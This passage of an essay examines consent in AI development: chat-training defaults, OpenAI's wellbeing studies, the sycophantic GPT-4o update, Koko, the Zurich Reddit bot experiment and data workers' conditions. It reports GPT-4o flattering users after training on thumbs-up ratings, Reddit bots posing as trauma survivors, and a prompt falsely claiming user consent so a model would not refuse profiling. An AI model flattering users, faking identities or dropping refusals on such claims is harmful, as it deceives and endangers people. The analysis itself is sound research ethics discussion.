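King and colleagues also report that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats. The four seem to be Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon. Google trains on the chats of teenagers aged 13 and over only if they opt in. Meta and OpenAI accept users from 13 and did not describe treating teenagers' chats differently, so the researchers infer that both train on them by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because the researchers write that it accepts users from 13 but list it in their summary table as accepting nobody between 13 and 18. Of the other two developers, Anthropic bars users under 18 but does not verify ages at sign-up, and Microsoft accepts minors but does not train on their chats when they are signed in.

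Under Point 1 of the Code, none of these minors' chats would be usable, including those of teenagers who opted in at Google. A fourteen-year-old who turns on the training switch has made an active choice but generally lacks the legal capacity to consent. Later rules let parents give permission. OpenAI has taken a step towards this and now says that a parent's or guardian's settings may limit whether a user can change the training switch. Microsoft's exclusion of minors' chats is simpler, and since Anthropic also manages without them, it is hard to see why the other companies need them.

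### One user and one pop-up

Anthropic's 2025 policy change is a good case because the company interrupted its users to ask them. Until September 2025, it trained on Claude users' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. It announced the change in late August in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

Suppose a woman on the free plan opens Claude in early September to finish a job application. She sees a pop-up about new terms, with a switch that allows Anthropic to train on her chats. The switch is already on. She can accept the terms now or wait until 8 October, after which she has to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Anthropic will keep her new and resumed chats for five years if she leaves the switch on, or for 30 days, as before, if she turns it off. She can change her choice later in the settings.

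**Capacity.** She has the capacity to consent because she is an adult and can enter into agreements. A sixteen-year-old who had lied about her age would lack it, and the pop-up would not have caught the lie.

**Freedom to refuse.** The pop-up does well on this test. She can turn the switch off and keep using the same Claude with all its features, and Anthropic then stores her chats for a much shorter time. Nobody threatens her or pays her. The October deadline is less coercive than it sounds, since she can choose "off" and continue. Because the deadline requires a choice, Anthropic does not treat complete silence as agreement, which is better than the defaults at OpenAI or Microsoft.

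If she accepts the terms without touching the switch, it is unclear whether she has made an affirmative decision. She may have been agreeing to the terms or just closing the window. Nobody can tell her click from that of a person who read the text, thought about it and was happy to help. A switch with no default setting would have separated the two, because each person would have had to choose.

**Disclosure.** Anthropic tells her the purpose (better models and better detection of harmful content), the retention period, and that it filters or obscures sensitive data. These are real disclosures, in much plainer language than a privacy policy. It also describes the benefits of taking part at some length. But the Code also requires disclosure of "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected", and Anthropic names none in the body of the announcement. The obvious one, which it could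 have explained in a sentence, is that language models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them. King and colleagues cite research suggesting that the risk from including any one piece of data is hard to estimate but not zero.

Anthropic cannot know whether the user understood what she agreed to, because it asked her nothing. It could have found out with the short comprehension quiz that Meyer suggests for corporate research terms, though the quiz would have annoyed many people.

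Anthropic presented all this as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more informative. Users had a choice before the change too, and what Anthropic altered was the result for people who did not make one. (In a footnote, King and colleagues have the direction the wrong way round, although they get it right in the body of their paper.)

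### Do people read and understand terms?

Anthropic's pop-up was short, but most of what users agree to is long, and evidence suggests that few people read long terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network, NameDrop. About 74 percent chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Those terms included clauses saying that users' data would be shared with the National Security Agency and their employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of participants missed these clauses.

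The participants knew they were taking part in research and had little at stake, so they may have been more careless than usual, but people who sign up for a real chatbot are usually in a hurry to use it. The more important limit is that the experiment used long documents. It is strong evidence against relying on privacy policies to inform users, but much weaker evidence against a window with three sentences and a switch.

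When a notice is short, the default matters more than the length. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) is the best-known demonstration of how defaults affect choices. They asked people online to imagine moving to a new place and to say whether they would be organ donors there. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent when they had to opt out and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default.

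King and colleagues argue that opt-out training is at odds with consent because most users never change a default. I think the third group complicates this argument.

Nearly as many people agreed when there was no default as under the opt-out, so in that experiment the opt-out matched people's active choices better than the opt-in did. The result for chat training could be the same or the opposite, since people may feel quite differently about private conversations than about their organs after death. A developer could find out by showing a sample of users a switch with no default setting. Until one does, the number of users who leave training on is weak evidence of how many agree to it.

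### Patients misunderstand too

Holding chatbot terms to a standard that medicine does not meet would be unfair. In *Quality of Informed Consent in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2001), Steven Joffe and colleagues surveyed 207 patients who had signed consent forms for cancer trials. About 70 percent did not recognise that the treatment was unproven, and 63 percent did not recognise that taking part might carry additional risk. Yet 90 percent were satisfied with the consent process, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that measure only whether users are happy with a company's privacy settings.

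Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies in *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (2015). About 76 percent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52 percent understood randomisation, and 55 percent could name at least one risk.

So the Code's requirement of "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" is often not met even in medical research, the field for which the judges wrote it. But chat training differs from those trials in three ways. The participants knew that they were in a trial and had talked to someone about it, whereas a chatbot user may not know that training happens at all. An ethics committee had also judged the risks acceptable before anyone signed, so a patient who misunderstood the form still had some protection. No independent body does this for chat training. The third difference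 favours the developers, because a trial drug can kill someone, while the likely harm from one chat in a training set is far smaller, so it is reasonable to demand less understanding. That argument is weaker for someone who has told a chatbot about an illness, an affair or a crime.

### Training without consent: legitimate interests

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so developers can avoid needing it if another ground applies. Where a company does rely on consent, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, quote the regulation's requirement of "a clear affirmative act" that is freely given, specific and informed. People can also withdraw their consent at any time. Under the regulation's preamble, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so a switch that is on by default would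 not meet the standard.

Most developers rely instead on "legitimate interests". This ground lets a company use personal data if its aim is legitimate, the data are necessary to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. People can object, but the company does not have to ask them first. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted that this ground can in principle cover AI training if the developer meets all three conditions.

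King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interests as its legal ground. These interests can be very broad. Wheeler quotes Anthropic's interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". Meta claimed the same ground in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, and announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would begin training on EU users' conversations with its chatbot. xAI (2025) cites its interest in more accurate models and lets Europeans object in their settings.

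Google claims legitimate interests as its ground for training on Europeans' written chats, so training goes ahead unless the user stops it. For voice recordings and live video it relies on consent, and the setting is off until the user turns it on. Google can evidently ask for consent, and offer a product to people who have not given it, when it decides that consent is needed. But a recording of someone asking about the weather is not obviously more sensitive than a typed account of their depression.

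One advantage of relying on legitimate interests, rather than calling an opt-out consent, is that nobody has to pretend that users agreed. The closest equivalent in research ethics is the Common Rule's waiver of consent, but a review board decides whether to grant that waiver, whereas under legitimate interests the developer weighs its own aims against its users' rights. xAI tells Europeans that it has carried out this balancing test and that they can contact the company to learn more about it. Regulators can overrule a company afterwards. King and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which European authorities stopped from operating after it built a facial recognition service from people's photographs without asking them. This is a check on the worst cases, but it gives individual users no say beforehand. The Nuremberg judges called consent "absolutely essential" and did not allow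 a researcher's good purpose to replace it.

### Is an easy opt-out enough?

A developer might reply that these concerns are out of proportion. Turning off a switch takes ten seconds, costs nothing at most companies and needs no explanation, whereas the prisoners the Nuremberg judges had in mind could not refuse. Users get a capable product, often free, and they benefit from better models too. Even the EFF, a digital rights group that is not friendly to the industry, asks only that users should "always be able to opt out" in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026).

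The reply is right that an easy opt-out leaves people free from coercion, and someone who knows about the setting and leaves it on has consented in any sense that matters. But the reply holds only if people know about the setting. Someone who has never heard of it is no more able to use it than a patient is able to refuse an experiment that nobody has mentioned. This is why the Code treats knowledge as part of consent, and an easy way to refuse cannot make up for a lack of knowledge.

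The developers' treatment of business customers also counts against the reply that an easy opt-out is freedom enough. A law firm or a bank is far better able to find a setting than the average user, yet OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. A decent explanation is that firms owe confidentiality to clients and would not buy the product otherwise. But ordinary users also type in other people's secrets, such as a friend's divorce or a colleague's illness, and those people have no way to opt out. The main difference is that businesses can bargain. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system and recommend that policymakers require opt-in for everyone.

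Opt-in would give developers less data, probably much less, and the users who agreed might not be typical. That is a real loss if the chats make models safer or more useful, but a manageable one, since Anthropic built competitive models under an opt-in rule until September 2025. A compromise that would lose less data is to ask every user once, with the switch preset to neither yes nor no and the main risk stated next to it. Anthropic would have needed only two small changes to do this.

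### Uses that nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin raise an objection that applies even to a perfect opt-in, which they call the scope problem. People can agree to let a company train on their data, but they cannot foresee what the trained model will produce. Their example is a voice actor who records audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could later deliver hate speech or financial advice. They argue that if informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, it is impossible in this case.

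This is a serious problem for a voice or a face, because the output can impersonate a particular person. It is less serious for an ordinary written chat, because one conversation among millions usually leaves no recognisable trace in what a model writes. The exception is the occasional memorised passage, which the developer can warn people about. The Code also does not require perfect foresight, and a developer can describe the hazards it expects in general terms, as researchers do when they ask for broad consent to future studies of stored samples.

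The objection also confuses what a developer cannot foresee with what it has not yet decided. Nobody can list every sentence a model will write, but a company chooses whether to use chats for a new purpose, and it can ask users again before it does. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook revised its privacy policy in December 2025 so that people's conversations with Meta's AI also help to personalise the ads they see. Google writes that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. Telling users is better than silence, but under the Code a new purpose would need a new decision from the user. Chats that have already been used to train a model are a harder problem, because it may be too late for users to change their minds.

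## What are people told when AI is tested on them?

Developers seem to have more reason to ask people's consent for testing than for training, because a test changes what happens to people, while training uses what they have already written. In practice, some testers give people a full consent form and others tell them nothing. OpenAI did both within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. What people are told depends more on who runs the test, and for what purpose, than on how much harm it could do.

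### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. They ran a trial in which every participant gave consent, and OpenAI separately analysed ordinary users' conversations without asking them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on accounts the researchers had set up. The researchers randomly gave each person a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots. They instructed the "engaging" voice to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the "neutral" voice to stay formal and composed. They assigned some people personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, assigned others impersonal topics, and let the rest choose. Across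 the nine resulting groups, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

This part of the work comes close to what the Code asks for. OpenAI and MIT had approval from an outside review board, and participants explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their conversations and analyse their data individually. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The consent form and every survey pointed people to mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use but found none.

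Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. Some stopped, so leaving was evidently possible, and the researchers excluded others who missed too many days or surveys. The weak point is the $100 payment for completing the full study. The rules on withdrawal do not protect unearned pay, so someone who wanted to stop on day 25 had a reason to carry on. But $100 is not excessive for a month of daily tasks, so it is hard to call this undue influence. Weekly payments would have reduced the pressure.

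The risk was worth asking about, because people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

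Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report the other half of the work, which covered over 3 million conversations. OpenAI counted each user's messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the model. It put anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 on a given day into a group of "power users" and followed their conversations for the rest of the study. It also drew a random sample of other voice users for comparison.

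A language model then answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or trying to relieve loneliness, whether the user had expressed a fear of addiction, and whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. The model moved on to narrower questions only if the answer to a broad one was yes. In all, it made about 36 million classifications. Any given label rarely or never applied to most users' conversations, but for a small number of users the labels applied to more than half.

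The work relied on OpenAI's own policy on user data for permission. Phang and colleagues write that it was in line with that policy, and they report neither review-board approval nor individual consent.

No employee read the conversations, and the study kept the labels but not the text, which is an important protection. However, OpenAI attached the labels to internal user identifiers so it could see how each person changed over time. It used the identifiers only to link labels with survey answers, but the study still produced a record that a particular account belongs to someone who seems lonely. The main analysis covered about 6,000 people whom OpenAI had picked because they talked to the chatbot so much. They were probably among the people with the most to lose from exposure.

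Phang and colleagues separate the two halves on principle. They think a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who opt in. On this view, changing someone's chatbot requires consent, but observing how they already use it does not. The distinction is reasonable and matches the difference between an experiment and a loss of privacy, but it does not explain why OpenAI couldn't have asked the users it observed. OpenAI surveyed these users through a pop-up in ChatGPT during the same study, and 4,076 people answered. It then linked power users' answers to the labels on their conversations. OpenAI could have used the same pop-up to ask whether they minded being observed.

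Asking for consent could have skewed the sample. People who agree to a study of emotional dependence may differ from those who refuse, and the heaviest users might have been the most likely to refuse. When Phang and colleagues compared survey answers with conversations, they had only about 400 people who had answered the survey and spoke mostly English. But instead of requiring people to opt in, OpenAI could have told them about the study and left out anyone who objected, and most people would probably have stayed in.

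### The GPT-4o update

About a month after the trial's results appeared, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, and this time it did not ask anyone to opt in. The new version had a noticeably different personality and turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

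Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks, and has experienced staff talk to the model to see whether it behaves well. It then runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and usage patterns. For the April 2025 update, the results were good and users seemed to like the new model.

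Some of the expert testers, however, were concerned about the model's change in tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. One change in the update was to reward the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The test then measured the finished model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would pass such a test more easily than one that had learned to help them.

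OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

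Nobody appears to know what the A/B test did to the people in it. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery and had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also wrote that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. These statements describe the released model and the risks of sycophancy, but do not identify anyone harmed in the test. OpenAI admits that the test lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. Reports of people who became deluded or dependent while using ChatGPT do not show what the test did either, because those people may have used many versions of the product over months.

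The test fails Point 1 of the Code because the users did not consent. OpenAI's account does not mention telling them they were in a test or asking them to join. They could stop using ChatGPT, but that is a poor substitute for being able to leave a test knowingly. A consent form might not have warned them of the fault, because OpenAI had not found it. But the Code says subjects should be told of hazards "reasonably to be expected", which include a risk that staff had been discussing for a while.

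The case also partly supports Meyer's warning about the A/B illusion, because the small test was much less dangerous than the release. If OpenAI had tested for longer and measured more than whether people were pleased, it would have exposed fewer people to the fault. But the case does not support the assumption that a test is harmless because users like the product, since people in the test may well have enjoyed the conversations that were worst for them.

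OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned, "in some cases", an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. In ordinary product testing, that phase would come closest to the consent that the March trial had obtained. But OpenAI planned to keep its existing A/B tests as well.

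### Koko

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online mental health service Koko, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to help support about 4,000 people. Koko's users write encouraging messages to each other, and GPT-3 drafted replies that they could edit or ignore. Morris wrote that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly and got them in half the time. But Koko soon withdrew the feature because the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

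Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that his first post had been badly worded, that the feature was opt-in, and that everyone had known about it while it ran. His two statements are hard to reconcile, because the first post described people learning about the machine, which they could not have done if they already knew. The people writing messages clearly chose to use GPT-3. Consent depends on whether the people reading the messages understood what they were getting, and Morris's account leaves that somewhat uncertain.

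### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI bots in the Reddit forum r/changemyview. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they award a symbol called a delta to commenters who persuade them. The researchers told neither the moderators nor the users about the bots, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

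According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly chose one of three kinds of reply for each suitable new post. A "generic" reply used only the text of the post. For a "personalised" reply, a language model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A "community aligned" reply came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. Language models then wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it looked human.

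The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that users later deleted, leaving 478. Among these, personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human commenters. Users who deleted their posts therefore removed themselves from the results without knowing that the results existed.

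The bots also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, one that commented "as a Black man" critical of Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. It found that the bots claimed an identity of their own in 43 percent of comments, referred to the other person's identity or experience in 46 percent, and appealed to personal experience, which no language model has, in nearly two-thirds.

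The profiling was a second kind of intrusion. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the researchers' instruction to the model that guessed people's traits. It said that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model should not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and the researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. The false claim deceived no human being, but it shows that the researchers knew informed consent would have made the profiling acceptable.

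#### The ethics committee and the aftermath

A university ethics committee had reviewed the study and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to the university's statement to 404 Media. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in published research, found that the researchers did not follow it. They still wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

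The researchers also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. In *META*, their announcement to the forum, the moderators reported that the committee had considered arguments based on people's values (CMV Mod Team, 2025). So even if the committee's opinion had amounted to full approval, it would not have covered the personalised arguments, which were the most intrusive part of the work.

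The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, and on 26 April they told the forum. The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator but had no power to block the paper, and that blocking it would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

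Responsibility for the study is less clear than the warning suggests. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards. If that is right, the committee had advised on a project that its university no longer ran. Neither the committee nor the university protected the people on Reddit.

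#### The defence and the reply

In their defence, the researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Previous studies mostly used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching, and such people may not argue or change their minds as they would in ordinary life. The researchers added that people come to r/changemyview to hear opposing arguments, and that one of the team had checked every comment for harm. In a Reddit post quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, they maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

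The point about paid volunteers is a good one. People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them are on their guard, unlike the people a propagandist would target. If AI can persuade strangers who don't know it is AI, the public has reason to want to know that. The defence that researchers checked the comments is much weaker. A researcher read the comment from the invented rape survivor and let it through, so the check did not cover what most people object to.

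Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. She rejected the idea that manipulating people through deception and without consent could be low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, said the study had damaged the forum, because its members now have to wonder whether they are arguing with bots. That harm extends to people the bots never replied to, and individual consent forms would not have prevented it.

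The moderators' main objection was that less harmful methods existed. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's past discussions, without posting anything. Other researchers have studied persuasion openly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments in which every participant gave informed consent and three institutions' review bodies approved the work. These methods cannot fully reproduce an unsuspecting audience, but they answer enough of the researchers' question to make the secrecy hard to justify.

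The results weaken the defence further. The personalised replies did about as well as the generic ones (18 and 17 percent, with widely overlapping margins of error), so the study's main finding did not depend on profiling, its most invasive part. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, and a finding that profiling adds little has some value. But they could have tested the generic replies first, then asked the committee about the personalised ones.

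The researchers later issued a "full and deeply felt apology" for the discomfort they had caused.

### When may researchers mislead people or skip consent?

The Belmont Report and professional rules both relax the Code's ban on deceit. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if a study has significant value and cannot feasibly be done without it. The code forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain any deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data.

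These rules are mostly written for people who know that they are in a study but not what it is about. A participant might agree to a study of how people read the news and find out later that some of the stories were fake. The psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work on misinformation research Swissinfo describes, accept that kind of deception but say researchers must still tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research. Not telling people that a study exists goes further and requires a waiver of consent.

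Samia Hurst is a bioethicist at the University of Geneva and a member of Switzerland's national commission on biomedical ethics. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, a Horizons interview about the Zurich case, she explains when she would accept a study that informs participants only afterwards. The study should carry only the sort of risk that people meet in daily life. There should be no other scientific way to answer the question, and the answer should be worth having. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what they did and why, and let them withdraw their data. If the research happens inside a community, the researchers also need permission from whoever runs it, as they would in a school.

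**The Zurich experiment** fails most of these conditions. Hurst thinks the bot posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a member of the committee. Nobody asked the moderators, who have written that they would have refused. Their likely refusal should not count as a reason that asking was impracticable, because a rule that let researchers skip consent whenever they expected a refusal would protect nobody. The researchers did eventually tell the moderators, which is better than Facebook did after its 2012 experiment on users' emotions. But a message to moderators does not explain the study to each person or give them a chance to withdraw their data.

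**OpenAI's analysis of conversations** has a better case for a waiver of consent. The risk to each user was small as long as the labels stayed inside the company, and it is worth knowing who becomes dependent on chatbots. But the study would not meet the requirement to tell people afterwards. The Common Rule also requires that the research could not practicably be done without a waiver, and the pop-up survey suggests that it could have been. A board might reasonably have granted the waiver anyway to avoid a biased sample, on condition that OpenAI notified users and let them object.

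Ordinary A/B tests would often qualify, as Meyer argues, but the April 2025 test is a harder case. Many people use ChatGPT for very personal advice, and OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised this before the update. Making a chatbot more agreeable is not obviously a minimal risk for someone in a crisis. The March paper's principle that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being seems like it should apply here.

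OpenAI could correctly reply that it was testing a product, not studying anyone's well-being. This exposes a flaw in the principle, which requires a company to ask users first if it measures whether a new personality makes them lonelier, but not if it changes the personality and measures only their ratings. Users face the same chatbot either way, and the company that looks more carefully for harm has the heavier duty. It would be better to base the duty to ask on what the change might do to people.

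Koko's test would have been the easiest to do properly. Koko could have added a line to each message telling recipients that an AI had helped write it, which was the fact that mattered most. Morris's own report suggests that this would have spoiled the effect. But if a comforting message works only while its reader is mistaken about who wrote it, that is a reason not to send it.

Telling participants what to expect does not have to ruin a study. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which presents a tool for putting chatbots into online studies, recommends that consent forms clearly state that participants will talk to a language model, not a human. It also notes the objection that participants may then react to the idea of AI instead of to the conversation. The objection seems even stronger for a study of how people respond to manipulation.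 Yet in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers warned participants that some chatbot scenarios might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and let them skip any scenario or withdraw without penalty. Two of the 36 participants withdrew, and the rest chose to read and discuss every scenario.

That design works when people are judging examples of manipulation, but it would not work for measuring whether manipulation succeeds. For that, researchers can ask people to consent to being deceived. The revised Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies from most of its requirements, and researchers may use deception in them if participants have agreed beforehand that they may be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it.

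A developer could do the same on a larger scale. It could invite users to join a testing group and tell them that it may change their chatbot's personality without notice over the next six months, that some versions may be worse for them, that it will tell them afterwards which ones they had, and that they can leave whenever they like. Volunteers would not know on any given day whether they were in a test, so their behaviour would stay fairly natural. They would differ somewhat from other users, and the developer would need to allow for that in interpreting the results. Meyer's worry about consent under monopoly would not arise, because anyone who declined could go on using the ordinary product.

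## Can paid red-teamers and data workers refuse?

People who red-team models or label data for a living can decline the next task, since no contract forces them to open it. But unlike people in an opt-in test group, who lose nothing by declining, they lose pay and may lose the account through which they get their work. The Nuremberg judges never had to decide whether financial need alone can take away a person's "free power of choice".

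### From the developer to the worker

Some developers have their own red teams, but they also buy a lot of this work from outside. A developer typically contracts with a vendor such as Scale AI or Mercor, which hands out tasks to freelancers through an online platform. In Kenya and elsewhere, outsourcing companies take these contracts and employ the workers directly.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows one worker through this chain. Katya, who used a false name because she feared retaliation, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, which used an AI interviewer. She closed the page because it looked like a scam. Some weeks later, she was still unemployed and urgently needed somewhere to live, so she did the interview. The job came with a contract, a background check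 and monitoring software on her computer, and she signed at once.

Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. The managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and did not say what the project was for. She liked the work and thought it paid well. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for rent. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

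Nobody threatened Katya, and she was glad of the job. The clearest failure under Point 1 of the Code is disclosure, since nobody told her the purpose of the work or whose model she was training. The pressure on her came partly from her circumstances and partly from Mercor, which cancelled the first project without warning and made it hard for her to turn down the second.

Others who do this work are much freer to refuse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates among the people who train AI, but also people with full-time jobs who do it in their spare time. Someone with a salary from another job can refuse any task she dislikes. She may have signed the same contract as Katya, so the contract cannot show whose consent was free.

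At the lower end of the market, pay is much worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of the median week earns less than $12 an hour. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer. These figures are rough because the survey was small and, with a union involved, may have reached the unhappiest workers.

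Accounts on the platforms are valuable enough to be sold on a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the sale of European accounts for AI training, with one advertisement showing a dashboard from Outlier, Scale AI's platform. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the companies that manage this work.

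The platforms also monitor their workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reports that Outlier has 900,000 workers and that noyb, a European privacy group, was filing complaints about how the platform tracks them. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports five complaints in four countries, which also challenge Outlier's biometric checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Still, if workers must accept the monitoring to get any paid tasks, their agreement shows only that they preferred monitored work to no work from the platform.

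### What the work does to people

Raters read what models write, and some of it is violent, sexual or hateful. Red-teamers have to get the model to produce such material, record how harmful it is, and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks of its own, because the worker plays the part of someone malicious. They base this on research into other professions, not on a new survey. Among other comparisons, they liken red-teaming a chatbot to a virtual-reality version of Milgram's shock experiment. People in that study showed signs of stress while "shocking" a woman they knew was computer-generated, and some stress even when she communicated only by text.

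Pendse and colleagues also cite earlier research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Nobody knows how common this is, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects. Researchers know more about content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) reports potential harm to moderators' mental health. It used an international sample of contractors and an American sample with a comparison group in technical support and data labelling. Technical support workers may already be unusually distressed, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of moderation.

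Some red-teaming projects deliberately recruit the people a model's output is most likely to hurt, because members of a stereotyped group are good at spotting the stereotypes. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) warns that such projects can end up taking a community's insights without adequate protection or recognition. A general warning about offensive content poorly describes the hazard for these workers, who may spend an hour reading insults about themselves.

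#### What workers may not say

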